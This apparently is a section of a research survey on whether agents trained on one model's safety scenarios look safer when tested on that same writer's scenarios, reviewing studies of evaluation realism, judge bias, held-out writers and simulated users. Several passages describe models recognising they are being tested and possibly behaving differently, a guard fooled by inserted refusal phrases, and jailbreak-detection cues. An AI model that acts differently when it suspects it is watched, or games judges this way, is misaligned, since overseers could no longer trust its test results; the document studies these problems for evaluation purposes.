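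Writers probably do repeat the same dangers. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) lists generating sufficiently diverse scenarios at scale among the main challenges in testing models' behaviour. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a set of 400 scenarios about agents that covertly pursue their own goals, used three writer models and varied the harm, the agent's long-term goal and the tools, with 935 combinations of tool categories. But no one seems to have measured how much a writer's repeated dangers raise a safety score, so this route is a hypothesis. A writer table would also not show the effect if A and B wrote about the same dangers.

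### Recognising an artificial test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. An agent that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, or it might behave worse because deleting imaginary files does no harm. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), suspecting that the environment is simulated could make misbehaviour more common than in deployment, while suspecting a test of alignment could make it rarer. Most of the models in that investigation considered, in a majority of runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated.

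This route adds to the same-writer gap only if training on A's scenarios changes how the agent responds to A's artificial details in particular. If A's and B's scenarios look equally artificial, both scores shift together and the gap stays the same. If A's look more artificial to every agent, the shift counts as test difficulty. No published experiment appears to test whether training has this effect, so this route is a hypothesis about what causes the gap. There is far more evidence on whether models recognise tests and which features they recognise them by.

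Petri is a testing tool in which one model writes the scenario and then simulates the user and the tools. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a judge one Petri transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the Petri transcript half the time. In 50 runs of coding tasks where the agent had an opportunity to cheat, the judge picked the Petri transcript only 4.6% of the time. When the simulator could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the figure rose to 32.8%, and the judge complained far less often that the transcript was "too clean".

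These results show that invented surroundings can reveal a test, but they don't separate the effect of prose style from that of the rest of the scenario. A companion study, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, comes closer to doing so. The researchers gave Petri a generator that imitates real users' prompts and ran it on five scenarios that tested whether a model would flatter or give in to the user. Judged on the opening message alone, the tests passed for real 47% of the time, up from 23%, but whole conversations became no more convincing. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour less often (7% of transcripts, down from 21%), but it still cited overly neat stories and harmful subject matter. The writer's prose was therefore one of several clues, and removing it wasn't enough to make whole conversations more convincing.

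Other experiments also suggest that models recognise tests by their subject matter. In *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, researchers reworded tests of covert misbehaviour three to five times, until the scenarios barely worked as tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still put the probability that they were tests at 90% to 98%. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated ordinary coding tasks that even the best model they tried could tell from real ones only 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. The same simulator's scenarios about sabotaging safety research were easier to recognise. Real conversations can raise suspicion for the same reason. Kissane and colleagues' judge rated real harmful chats as less realistic than real harmless ones. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes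 10 sessions with misaligned behaviour among the 30 real ones used for comparison, so that misbehaviour doesn't give the test away.

Smaller models seem to rely more on a prompt's form to judge whether it is a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, the format of the task and made-up details such as mock websites accounted for over 90% of the reasons given. Near 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and the models reasoned more about the prompt's purpose. A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, but Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found a similar reliance on form when they varied format and purpose separately.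 Several models that had seemed able to detect tests then did no better than chance.

It is less clear that recognising a test makes models behave more safely. Nayan and colleagues added different framings to 200 harmful requests and averaged the results over 35 models. Compliance fell from 18.0% without added framing to 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, which fits the idea that models behave better when tested. But compliance was even lower, at 12.2%, when the prompt said the situation was real. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the tests became more realistic.

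Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, got mixed results with newer models. A copy of the model under test criticised each of the simulator's moves and picked the most lifelike version. This raised the rate at which tests passed as real from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Misbehaviour scores rose for Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. But the more lifelike tests also made harmful requests subtler and more gradual. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, that the new scenarios no longer provoked. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute the changes in score to this difference in content, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recognising a test.

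The realism figures may not be fully reliable. *Measuring eval awareness* reports that Sonnet 4.5, the judge that Kissane and colleagues used, favoured the second transcript in each pair by 30 to 43 percentage points. When it scored transcripts one at a time, it rated every simulated transcript below every real one. Comparisons between two versions of a test are probably more reliable than the percentages on their own.

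To check the prediction in the table, a developer needs real tasks for comparison. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes one way to get them. A new model is given the beginnings of real, de-identified conversations and writes the next response in each. No model invents the user's situation, so there is no scenario writer to recognise.

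### A judge that favours familiar text

A judge may also respond more to how a transcript reads than to what the agent did. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) shows this weakness in safety guards, models that label responses as harmful or harmless. In two widely used training sets for guards, answers to harmful prompts are almost always labelled harmless if they contain a refusal phrase. Adding such a phrase to a harmful answer could then change the guard's verdict, and this also worked on the released models LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard. A judge with the same weakness might pass an agent that promises to be careful and then deletes the photographs.

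The judge's preference for an agent's wording can produce a same-writer gap only if it depends on whether the same writer produced the training and test scenarios. If the judge gave an agent trained on A's scenarios higher scores for its wording with both test writers, the effect would appear in the table as better training. A gap could arise if A's notes to the judge describe safe conduct in words the agent learned from A's training examples, while B's notes use different words. This is more likely when the agent has trained on complete interactions written by A.

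Such matches are easier to miss when one model has several roles. In *SchemeArena*, Qwen3-32B was one of the three writers and one of the agents used to try out the scenarios. It also judged which scenarios to keep and rated how realistic they were. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the related concern that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions.

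Some evidence points against a large effect. Petrova and Burden used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge 904 scenarios and compared it with human raters on 50 of them. The scores correlated at 0.84, and the judge showed negligible favouritism towards Claude models. However, the judge and the raters largely disagreed about which faults they had seen (an agreement score of 0.11 out of 1), so similar scores may rest on different cues. Petrova and Burden did not test whether the judge favours agents whose training writer also wrote the test, so that remains a hypothesis. Where the outcome is concrete, a developer can avoid relying on the judge by using a program to search the recorded commands for the one that deleted the photographs.

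## Text classifiers tested on writers absent from training

If a model learns its training writer's habits, it should do worse on text by a different writer. Researchers have tested this prediction mostly with text classifiers, which don't take actions or use tools, so the results can't establish how an agent would behave. But retraining a classifier takes little compute, so researchers can do it many times with different writers left out and check whether a lower score comes from an unfamiliar writer or a harder test.

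### Crowdworkers as writers

The advice to test classifiers on writers absent from training predates model-written training data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) gave it for crowdsourced datasets, where a few people often write most of the examples. The paper studied three such datasets. For OpenBookQA, workers wrote multiple-choice questions, including the wrong answers, from a given scientific fact. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions that linked two everyday concepts. For MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it, or did neither.

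The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, on each dataset. They first added a code for the writer to every example, to see whether knowing the writer would help the model. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance.

BERT could also recognise some writers from their text alone. It reached F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, but scored below 0.5 for the five most productive MNLI writers. F1 combines the share of a classifier's identifications that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

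Geva and colleagues then held out each of the five most productive writers in turn. They also held out five different groups of five writers who had each written little. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a random split of the same size, so a negative number means BERT did worse on the unfamiliar writers.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | One productive writer held out | Five minor writers held out |
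|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | −13.5 to +8.2 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | −3.8 to +7.7 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | −3.0 to +4.6 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The largest drop, 23 points, comes from a test set of only about 44 questions and varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. However, performance fell by more than 12 points on all five groups of minor OpenBookQA writers, which is hard to attribute to chance. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, and BERT often did better on a held-out writer than on the random split.

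### Separating unfamiliar writers from hard ones

These comparisons have the same weakness as the top row of a writer table, because some people simply write harder questions than others. Geva and colleagues dealt with this by gradually introducing BERT to the held-out writer:

1. Train on everyone except one productive writer, and test on that writer's examples.
2. Move a random 10% of those examples into the training set, and remove the same number of other examples so that the training set stays the same size.
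3. Train again and test on the writer's remaining examples. Repeat with 20% and 30%.

Adding a few of the writer's questions to the training data should raise the score quickly if the questions are only unfamiliar, but make little difference if they are hard in themselves.

On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five productive writers. This took few examples, since 10% of one writer's OpenBookQA questions was about 36 to 131. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, although 10% of a productive writer's work was roughly 1,000 to 4,000 examples. Geva and colleagues conclude that differences between MNLI writers mostly reflect how difficult their examples are. They suggest that BERT was less sensitive to any one MNLI writer because the dataset is large and the work is spread more evenly across writers, but the experiment can't separate those two causes.

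The rise occurred even for writers on whom BERT had already scored higher than on the random split. On one CommonsenseQA writer's questions, it had scored 7.7 points higher. Those questions were apparently so easy that a developer who looked only at that score would have seen no problem with unfamiliar writers.

The researchers ran the control only on the productive writers, so it doesn't show how much of the 23-point fall was due to unfamiliarity. It also doesn't identify what BERT learned from the added examples, which could have been the writer's phrasing, favourite subjects or habitual way of making up wrong answers.

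### Language models as writers

*RoSE* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest thing to a full writer table for model-written text. It was meant to help developers choose which model should write their training data. For example, a developer building a Welsh classifier may have several models that can write Welsh but no human test set to compare the results on.

They used six open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, in eleven languages. The models wrote texts for three tasks: classifying the sentiment of a text, its topic, or the intent behind a request to a virtual assistant. That makes 33 combinations of task and language. For each combination, every model wrote 100 texts per label, using prompts that included ten human-written examples. The researchers then trained a small classifier on one model's texts and tested it on texts by the other five. With S[i,j]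 now standing for the F1 score of a classifier trained on writer i and tested on writer j, the measure is

RoSE score of writer i = average of S[i,j] over all j ≠ i

RoSE recommends the model with the highest score as the writer. Cegin and colleagues checked this by also testing every classifier on human-written text. RoSE had picked the best writer in 20 of the 33 cases, compared with 12 for always choosing the largest model and 5 for choosing at random. Classifiers trained on text from RoSE's choice scored on average 0.76 F1 points below those trained on text from the best writer, compared with 2.52 points below for the largest model.

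Test text written by several other models can usefully stand in for human text, at least for ranking training sources. This depended heavily on the ten human examples in the prompts. Without them, three simpler selection methods did better than RoSE, and the classifiers' F1 on human text fell by an average of 8.45 points. RoSE outperformed the other methods once it used three test models, but with two the result could be badly skewed. A developer who holds out only one model to write an agent's tests may have the same problem.

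RoSE deliberately omits results for classifiers tested on text from the same writer they were trained on, and these results don't appear in the text or tables of the paper or its appendix. The study therefore can't show whether classifiers did better on their own training writer's text or, more importantly here, whether a same-writer test would predict performance on human text less well than a test on a different writer's text. The missing results would be easy to produce, since the researchers released their data and all the fine-tuning in the study took about 200 hours of computing on one type of GPU.

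The results on human text show how much training writers can differ in quality. In Hebrew topic classification, training on texts by Llama 3 70B gave an F1 of 72.9, while texts by Qwen2.5 14B gave 46.6. In English intent classification, scores ranged from 80.3 to 92.7 across the six writers. Differences this large could easily hide a same-writer bonus if the gap formula didn't allow for training quality. Geva and colleagues' control largely avoids the problem by replacing only a small part of the training set.

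### Detectors of machine-written text

Held-out-writer experiments are much more common for detectors, classifiers that try to tell machine-written text from human text. Researchers train a detector on text by some models and test it on text by others.

A detector's task is to recognise who wrote a text, so it should learn the writer's style. A safety-trained agent that relied on that style would be using a misleading shortcut. These experiments can show how closely one model's style resembles another's, but not whether a system with a different task would come to rely on it.

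In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to label academic texts as human, machine or mixed. The training texts were student theses and paper abstracts, with machine text from four model families. They tested the classifier on a new subject, essays from an English-language exam, and on new writers, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. The scores are particularly useful because the subject and the writer change both separately and together.

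| Accuracy | Models seen in training | New models |
|---|---|---|
| Academic texts | 93.7% | 92.7% |
| Exam essays | 72.7% | 67.7% |

On familiar subjects, changing the model that wrote the text lowered the score by one point, which is within the variation between runs. Changing the subject lowered it by 21 points. When the subject was new, changing the model lowered the score by five points, so a test of new writers on familiar subjects could understate how much the writer matters on less familiar ones.

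Further training on a small set of exam essays raised accuracy from 72.7% to 91.5%, and from 67.7% to 88.2% when the models were also new. As in Geva and colleagues' control, the quick recovery suggests that the essays were unfamiliar rather than inherently hard to classify. Here, though, the extra examples were added to the earlier training instead of replacing any of it. The researchers couldn't run the same check for new models on academic texts because the benchmark has no suitable extra data.

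In this experiment, changing the subject also changes the human writers, since different people write exam essays and theses. A second experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests that this matters. They trained a detector on nine kinds of text, such as news and reviews, and tested it on a tenth, with the same pool of models throughout. The detector rated 60.4% of the human texts at least 95% likely to be machine-written. Much of the errors' increase on a new subject therefore came from misclassifying text by unfamiliar people, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of what they wrote about from the effect of how they wrote.

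*C-ReD* (Qing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Chinese text. A large RoBERTa detector trained on text from seven models had an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on text from two models it had never seen, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher machine score than a random human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On school-leaving exam essays, Claude's text was easier to detect than text from any of the seven training models.

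With GPT-4o as the only model, a smaller detector trained on film reviews scored 1.00 on film reviews but 0.58 on news. When trained on news, it scored 0.98 on film reviews, so the size of the drop depends on which subject is used for training. The experiments with new models and new subjects don't fairly compare the effects of changing the writer and changing the subject, because the detector tested on new models had trained on seven models and all five subjects, while the one tested on new subjects had trained on only one subject.

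Detectors trained on a single model's text can transfer well to other models. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained detectors on ChatGPT's answers to questions in the HC3 collection and tested them on answers by five other models. One detector, RoBERTa, had an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.993. Another, DeBERTa, fell to between 0.499 and 0.607 on a second collection, ELI5, whichever model had written the answers. This drop seems to have had more to do with DeBERTa than with the questions, because about 69% of HC3 comes from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, and a third detector, ELECTRA, still scored at least 0.910 on ELI5.

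### When a new model hurts as much as a new subject

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, found no such advantage for new models. They used ten kinds of text and 30 models from seven families, and trained simple classifiers on 284 linguistic features, such as parts of speech and variety of vocabulary. F1 fell by an average of 11.7 points when the model family was absent from training and 10.3 points when the kind of text was absent.

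Results for individual model families varied widely around the average, from a fall of 35.4 points for EleutherAI's models to a rise of 5.5 for OpenAI's. The design explains part of this variation. The familiar-family classifier trained on machine text from that family only, while the unfamiliar-family classifier trained on machine text from all six others. For OpenAI's models, the benefit of more varied training text seems to have outweighed the lack of familiarity. A fair test of familiarity would have kept the amount and variety of training text equal.

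In the same study, a classifier using all 284 features had an F1 of 83.2% on models and kinds of text seen in training, while one using only three measures of vocabulary richness had about 78%. On new models and new kinds of text, the full classifier scored 81.1% and the three-feature classifier scored 89.4%. A developer who relied on a random split would therefore have chosen the classifier that did worse on new text.

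*Detecting the Machine* also includes a table of the right shape for measuring a same-writer gap, with five models as training writers and the same five as test writers. The classifiers work on embeddings of the answers. The paper reports only some of the cells:

| Training writer | Test writer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.976 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.844 |
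| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B | 0.992 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.818 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.941 |

The drops of 0.13 and 0.17 are weaker evidence of a same-writer bonus than they look, because both occur on the same test writer, Llama 3.1 8B, and the table doesn't include a classifier trained on that model. Llama's answers may be hard for any classifier to distinguish from human ones. The same-writer scores may also be too high. Baidya and colleagues describe separate training and test sets for the human texts in this experiment but mention none for the machine texts. If the test reused machine texts from training, the classifiers could have scored well by memorizing them.

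It is also unclear how to choose a sufficiently different test writer. In the same study, the two Qwen2.5 models were closest to ChatGPT in DeBERTa's internal representation, yet they caused some of the largest falls in the performance of the detector trained on ChatGPT. Overall, similarity to ChatGPT was weakly related to the size of the fall, and only one of six correlations was statistically significant. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the model with the most different style will provide the hardest test. *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) argues that new models bring quirks of style and meaning that differ in kind from a change of subject, so training methods designed for new subjects may not help with new writers.

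### Detecting harmful answers from a new model

One experiment is closer to safety, though it concerns text given to a judge rather than scenarios given to an agent. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content it is supposed to refuse. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, trained a classifier to recognise successful jailbreaks from the words in a model's response, then tested it on other models' responses.

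A classifier trained on responses from a small Qwen2.5 model had an AUROC of 0.95 on responses from a larger Qwen2.5 model, but 0.52 on Gemma's, which is close to chance. A classifier trained on responses from distilgpt2, a much weaker model, scored 0.82 on Gemma's responses, higher than the 0.67 scored by one trained on Gemma's own responses.

This reversal may have occurred because few jailbreaks worked on Gemma, so it supplied only four successful ones to learn from, while distilgpt2 supplied 16. A safer model can be a worse source of training examples for a detector. With so few cases, though, any of these scores could change a lot if the experiment were repeated.

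The classifier's strongest cues show why transfer was unreliable. None of its top 50 signs of a successful jailbreak was a term for something harmful, and about a third were phrases typical of instructions, such as "start by" and "here are". It could therefore mistake a polite refusal that listed sources of help for a successful jailbreak. The labels may have encouraged this, because one of the automatic rules used to produce them checked for instruction-like content. A judge trained on one model's agent transcripts could also come to rely on phrasing, and then misjudge an agent that writes differently.

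### What carries over to agents

Geva and colleagues' control should work for agents with little change. A developer can train one agent without writer B's scenarios, train a second with some of B's scenarios replacing a small share of the training set, and test both on the rest of B's scenarios. A much higher safety score for the second agent would suggest that B's scenarios were unfamiliar to the first. The added scenarios would have to match those they replace in risk categories and tools.

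Agent data also seem more exposed to the problem because they may come from fewer writers. OpenBookQA, where unfamiliar writers lowered performance the most, had 84 writers, and the most productive wrote 24% of the questions. A scenario pipeline may rely on one to three models, and a single model wrote most of the suite by Jia and colleagues. But many detectors transferred well between models, so replacing one model with another may change less than replacing one person with another. No experiment cited here compares the two kinds of replacement on the same task.

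The effect sizes don't carry over to agents. BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards and learn nearly everything about the task from the fine-tuning examples. An agent starts safety training with far more knowledge, so it may have less need to rely on the writer's habits, but it may also be better at detecting them. The classifier results don't show which matters more.

A classifier reads a finished text, whereas an agent's next input depends on what it has just done, because the simulator responds to each step. If a new writer's style changes how the agent handles the opening request, the agent may end up in a situation the writer did not plan. A difference in style could then change the danger in the scenario.

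## Agents trained with one simulated user and tested with another

Developers also train assistants and agents in live conversation with a simulated user. This resembles the same-writer problem more closely than training a text classifier does, because the simulated user writes part of the situation the assistant has to handle.

### Assistants that differ only in their training simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained four copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with a different simulator playing the user. The assistants had no tools, so they were chatbots and not agents. After each training conversation of up to five exchanges, two judge models scored how helpful the assistant had been, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring behaviour more likely. Only the simulator varied:

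- The basic role-player received a goal, such as making a text more concise, and an instruction to act like a human user. It wrote every user message.
- The seeded role-player took over after a real person's opening message.
- The persona role-player did the same, but also followed a description that changed between conversations, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
- The fine-tuned simulator also took over after a real opening message. It had learned to imitate users from about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models.

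Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to get help with a writing task, such as a blog post or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better reply. The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so its training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the one trained with the basic role-player.

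The researchers also tested every assistant with every simulator, which gives a full writer table for simulated users. For testing only, they added a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on a separate set of conversations with other ChatGPT models. The scores are the judges' ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 100.

| Training simulator | Tested with basic role-player | Seeded role-player | Persona role-player | Fine-tuned simulator | Second fine-tuned simulator |
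|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.5 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Seeded role-player | 87.6 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Persona role-player | 87.6 | 86.3 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 15.6 points lower with the fine-tuned simulator than with the role-player. But the fine-tuned simulator is harder to work with, because it tends to withhold information and write ambiguous messages. The untrained assistant also scored 7.6 points lower with it, which leaves 8.0 points that difficulty doesn't explain. By the same calculation, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had an advantage of only 1.4 points with that simulator.

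The same-writer gap for this pair is the average of the two, 4.7 points. The formula gives the same result: ((88.5 − 72.9) − (88.7 − 82.5)) / 2. Across all four training simulators, the matching cells average 85.4 and the others 83.2, a gap of 2.2 points.

### Is the gap really familiarity?

The formula assumes that better training adds the same number of points on every test, which is doubtful here. All four trained assistants scored between 87.6 and 88.7 when tested with the basic role-player, so that simulator may be too easy to show which of them is better. The benefit of training with the fine-tuned simulator would then appear only in tests with harder simulators, and would look like a same-writer gap even if familiarity played no part.

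An easy test can hide a difference between two assistants, but it shouldn't reverse their order. The table has a few small reversals. The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 0.9 points above those trained with the seeded and persona role-players when the basic role-player was the user, but below both with every other simulator. The assistant trained with the seeded role-player beat the one trained with the persona role-player only when the seeded role-player was the user. These reversals look like effects of familiarity, but they are under a point, and Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulator, so repeating the training could change them.

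Another assistant in the study learned from real conversations, one reply at a time, with no simulator. It gained 19 to 22 points over the untrained assistant with all five test simulators. The assistant trained with the basic role-player gained 20 points with its own simulator but only 12 with each of the fine-tuned ones, so its training evidently taught something that didn't carry over well. It may have learned that simulator's habits, or it may have had too little practice with vague and awkward users. The second possibility resembles the route through familiar dangers.

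The quality of the training simulator mattered more than whether it matched the test simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator got the highest score in every column, including the three where another assistant was tested with its own training simulator. It did equally well with the second fine-tuned simulator, so it didn't depend on the exact model it had trained with, though the two simulators were closely related. Its lead over the assistant trained with the seeded role-player also grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator got longer, which could matter for agents that work over many steps.

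Testing with a held-out simulator can still give too favourable a result. The assistant trained with the basic role-player gained 12 points with a simulator it hadn't trained with, but people didn't prefer it to the untrained assistant. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the people worked only on writing tasks. The scores in the table also appear to come from the same judge models that supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to get high scores from those particular models.

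### One model can act as several writers

All the simulators in the table use the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the large differences between them come from how the researchers prompted or fine-tuned it.

Changing the model behind the simulated user made less difference than changing the type of simulated user. Suh and colleagues measured this on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the final reply and judges check it against a list of requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training with the basic role-player raised this to 53.6%, with the persona role-player to 57.7%, and with the fine-tuned simulator to 61.5%. When they replaced the model behind the persona role-player with a newer one, the assistant met 57.5% with Qwen3-14B and 59.2% with Qwen3-32B, neither a significant improvement.

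A developer who defines writers only by model name could therefore hold out the wrong thing, because two models with the same prompt may write more similar scenarios than one model with two different prompts. This fits the attribution evidence, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could almost always tell apart two copies of one model fine-tuned on different text. It would be sensible to record the prompt and any fine-tuning as well as the model's name, and to vary each separately. However, the replacement models here were also from the Qwen family, so a simulator from another developer might have made more difference.

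### Agents tested with nine unfamiliar users

In a broader test, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026, *MIMESIS*) trained copies of Qwen3-8B as agents on five kinds of task, including travel planning, customer service and persuasion. GPT-5.5 played the user for one copy, and MIMESIS played the user for two others. MIMESIS is a 9-billion-parameter simulator trained on human conversations to behave realistically, for example by changing requirements or ignoring a question. One of the two copies trained with MIMESIS also learned from coaching notes, which a model wrote after seeing how the simulated user reacted.

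The researchers tested the agents on eight kinds of task with nine user models not used in the agents' training. Five were general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and four were specialised simulators.

| Agent | Mean score with the nine users | Gain over the untrained agent, by user |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.5 | |
| Trained with GPT-5.5 | 26.1 | 5.6 to 9.7 |
| Trained with MIMESIS | 29.5 | 9.4 to 12.4 |
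| Trained with MIMESIS and coaching | 31.1 | 9.9 to 14.1 |

The gains persist with every unfamiliar user. The overall scores are hard to interpret because they don't match a plain average of the eight task scores, but ranking the agents within each task gives the same order. The nine users may also provide fewer than nine independent tests, since Mehri and colleagues found that most simulators behave similarly.

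We can't tell whether the gains shrank with unfamiliar users. Phan and colleagues plotted the rewards that some agents earned with their own training simulators, but gave no test scores with those simulators to compare with the scores for the nine unfamiliar users. RoSE also left out the same-writer results. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 gained 7.4 points when GPT-5.6 played the user, about the same as its average gain of 7.6, which is weak evidence against a strong effect of familiarity. If the agent had adapted closely to GPT-5.5, it might have gained more than usual with the next version.

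Persuasion was an exception to the overall gains. Although it was one of the five training tasks, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 did worse at it than the untrained agent with all eight simulated users in the test. With GPT-5.6, for example, the trained agent scored 45.2 and the untrained agent 57.5. The trained agent may have learned arguments that work only on GPT-5.5, or training may have made it worse at persuasion in general. Testing it with GPT-5.5 as the user could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

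The ninth user, Claude Opus 5, refused to take part in the persuasion tasks, so every agent scored zero with it. Such refusals may be more common in safety tests, because these can require the simulator to play someone who presses for a harmful action. A developer should check for refusals before attributing a low or high score to the agent.

### How far scores move when only the simulated user changes

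Two studies show how much test difficulty can depend on the user. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to handle customer-service requests while following company policy. Each study tested one agent and changed only the user.

The first study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), tested a GPT-4o agent on 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of them when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers hadn't trained the agent with any of these users, so the 9-point range is a difference in test difficulty (the term d_j in the additive model). An agent trained with Sonnet 4.5 as the user could therefore score 9 points lower when tested with Sonnet 3.7 than with Sonnet 4.5, even if there were no same-writer effect.

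Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. A GPT-5.2 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%, and lower with all four models built specifically to imitate users or human behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

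Phan and colleagues report an even larger difference for a GPT-5.5 agent. Its success rate was 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading models as users and 63.6% with people. However, the 63.6% is identical to the figure for the older GPT-5.2 agent with people. If it comes from the earlier study, some of the difference is due to the better agent.

People also vary as users. On 18 of the retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States and 50.0% with GPT-4o as the user. The rate was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. This gap is larger than the range across the four simulated users, so a test set written by a few similar people could misjudge how well an agent will do with other people.

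### What simulated users do differently

Zhou and colleagues describe most simulators as an "easy mode" for agents. Simulated users tend to give all the relevant details at once, stay polite, and rarely complain when something goes wrong. In their comparison, 29.0% of people's messages were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated users were more polite than people and asked questions about twice as often.

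Conversations with simulated users also fail for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of those with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. People more often caused the failure by misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. An agent trained with simulated users gets little practice in recovering from such mistakes, which could help explain why Suh and colleagues' basic role-player worked so poorly for training.

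Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person doesn't reliably make it more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings, some of its behavior became more like people's, but its overall similarity to human users on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check that the agents rank in the same order.

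### Why helpfulness results don't settle the safety question

All four studies measure helpfulness or task success, so none gives a same-writer gap for safety. The 2.2 and 4.7 points from Suh and colleagues' table are differences in a judge's rating of helpfulness and can't be converted into a share of scenarios in which an agent behaves safely.

Training that makes an agent succeed at more tasks with new users could also make it less safe, and these studies would not detect that. An agent that becomes more willing to complete tasks for unfamiliar users might also complete harmful ones more often, or finish ordinary ones recklessly, which Plaut's judges scored as helpful but unsafe.

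A simulated user's habits could affect an agent's safety in ways that a success rate doesn't measure. In the disk-space example, a cooperative simulated user might mention that the family photographs have no backup, while a real person might just ask for more space. An agent trained with the simulated user could learn to wait for such warnings instead of checking the files. An impatient person might also push the agent to skip a confirmation. Both effects are plausible, but these experiments didn't test for them.

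The experiments also varied only the user's side of the conversation. In many safety scenarios the danger is in a file, an email or a tool's output, and an agent may learn different habits from a simulator that writes those.

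## Safety-trained agents compared across scenario writers

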